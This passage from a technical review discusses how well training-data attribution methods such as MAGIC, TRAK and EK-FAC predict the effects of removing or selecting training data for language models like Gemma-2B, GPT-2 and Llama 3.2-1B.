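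MAGIC's result on Gemma-2B is the strongest that retraining has confirmed. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the model on instructions with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. With 1% of the instructions removed, MAGIC's predictions of the loss on exam-style questions had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. On GPT-2, MAGIC's LDS was also close to 1 when little data was removed.

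The Gemma result is impressive, but it concerns a modest change to a finished model. So do the tests on mT5, GPT-2 and Llama, which all removed data from fine-tuning or continued training. None of them retrained a model from scratch without some of its original training documents, so they don't show whether attribution works for what a language model learned in pretraining.

Data selection is another indirect test. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60% of WikiText-2 that TRAK ranked highest. The model had a lower loss than one trained on a random 60%, and scores from the pretrained model worked about as well as scores from the fine-tuned one. They also cite Engstrom and colleagues, who used datamodels from language models with 125 million parameters to choose useful data for one with 1.3 billion. These results show that the scores favour helpful data on the whole, but the scores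 could do so by measuring general quality and still be wrong about which documents caused a given answer.

Deng and colleagues used data selection to test their account of the errors. At each step of training, they scored candidate examples by their estimated effect some number of steps ahead and trained on the best ones. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but accumulates more error, so the best distance should grow as the learning rate falls. In a fully connected network on MNIST, the best distance was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. For Llama 3.2-1B, selecting examples during training by looking two steps ahead did at least as well as scoring them over a complete earlier run.
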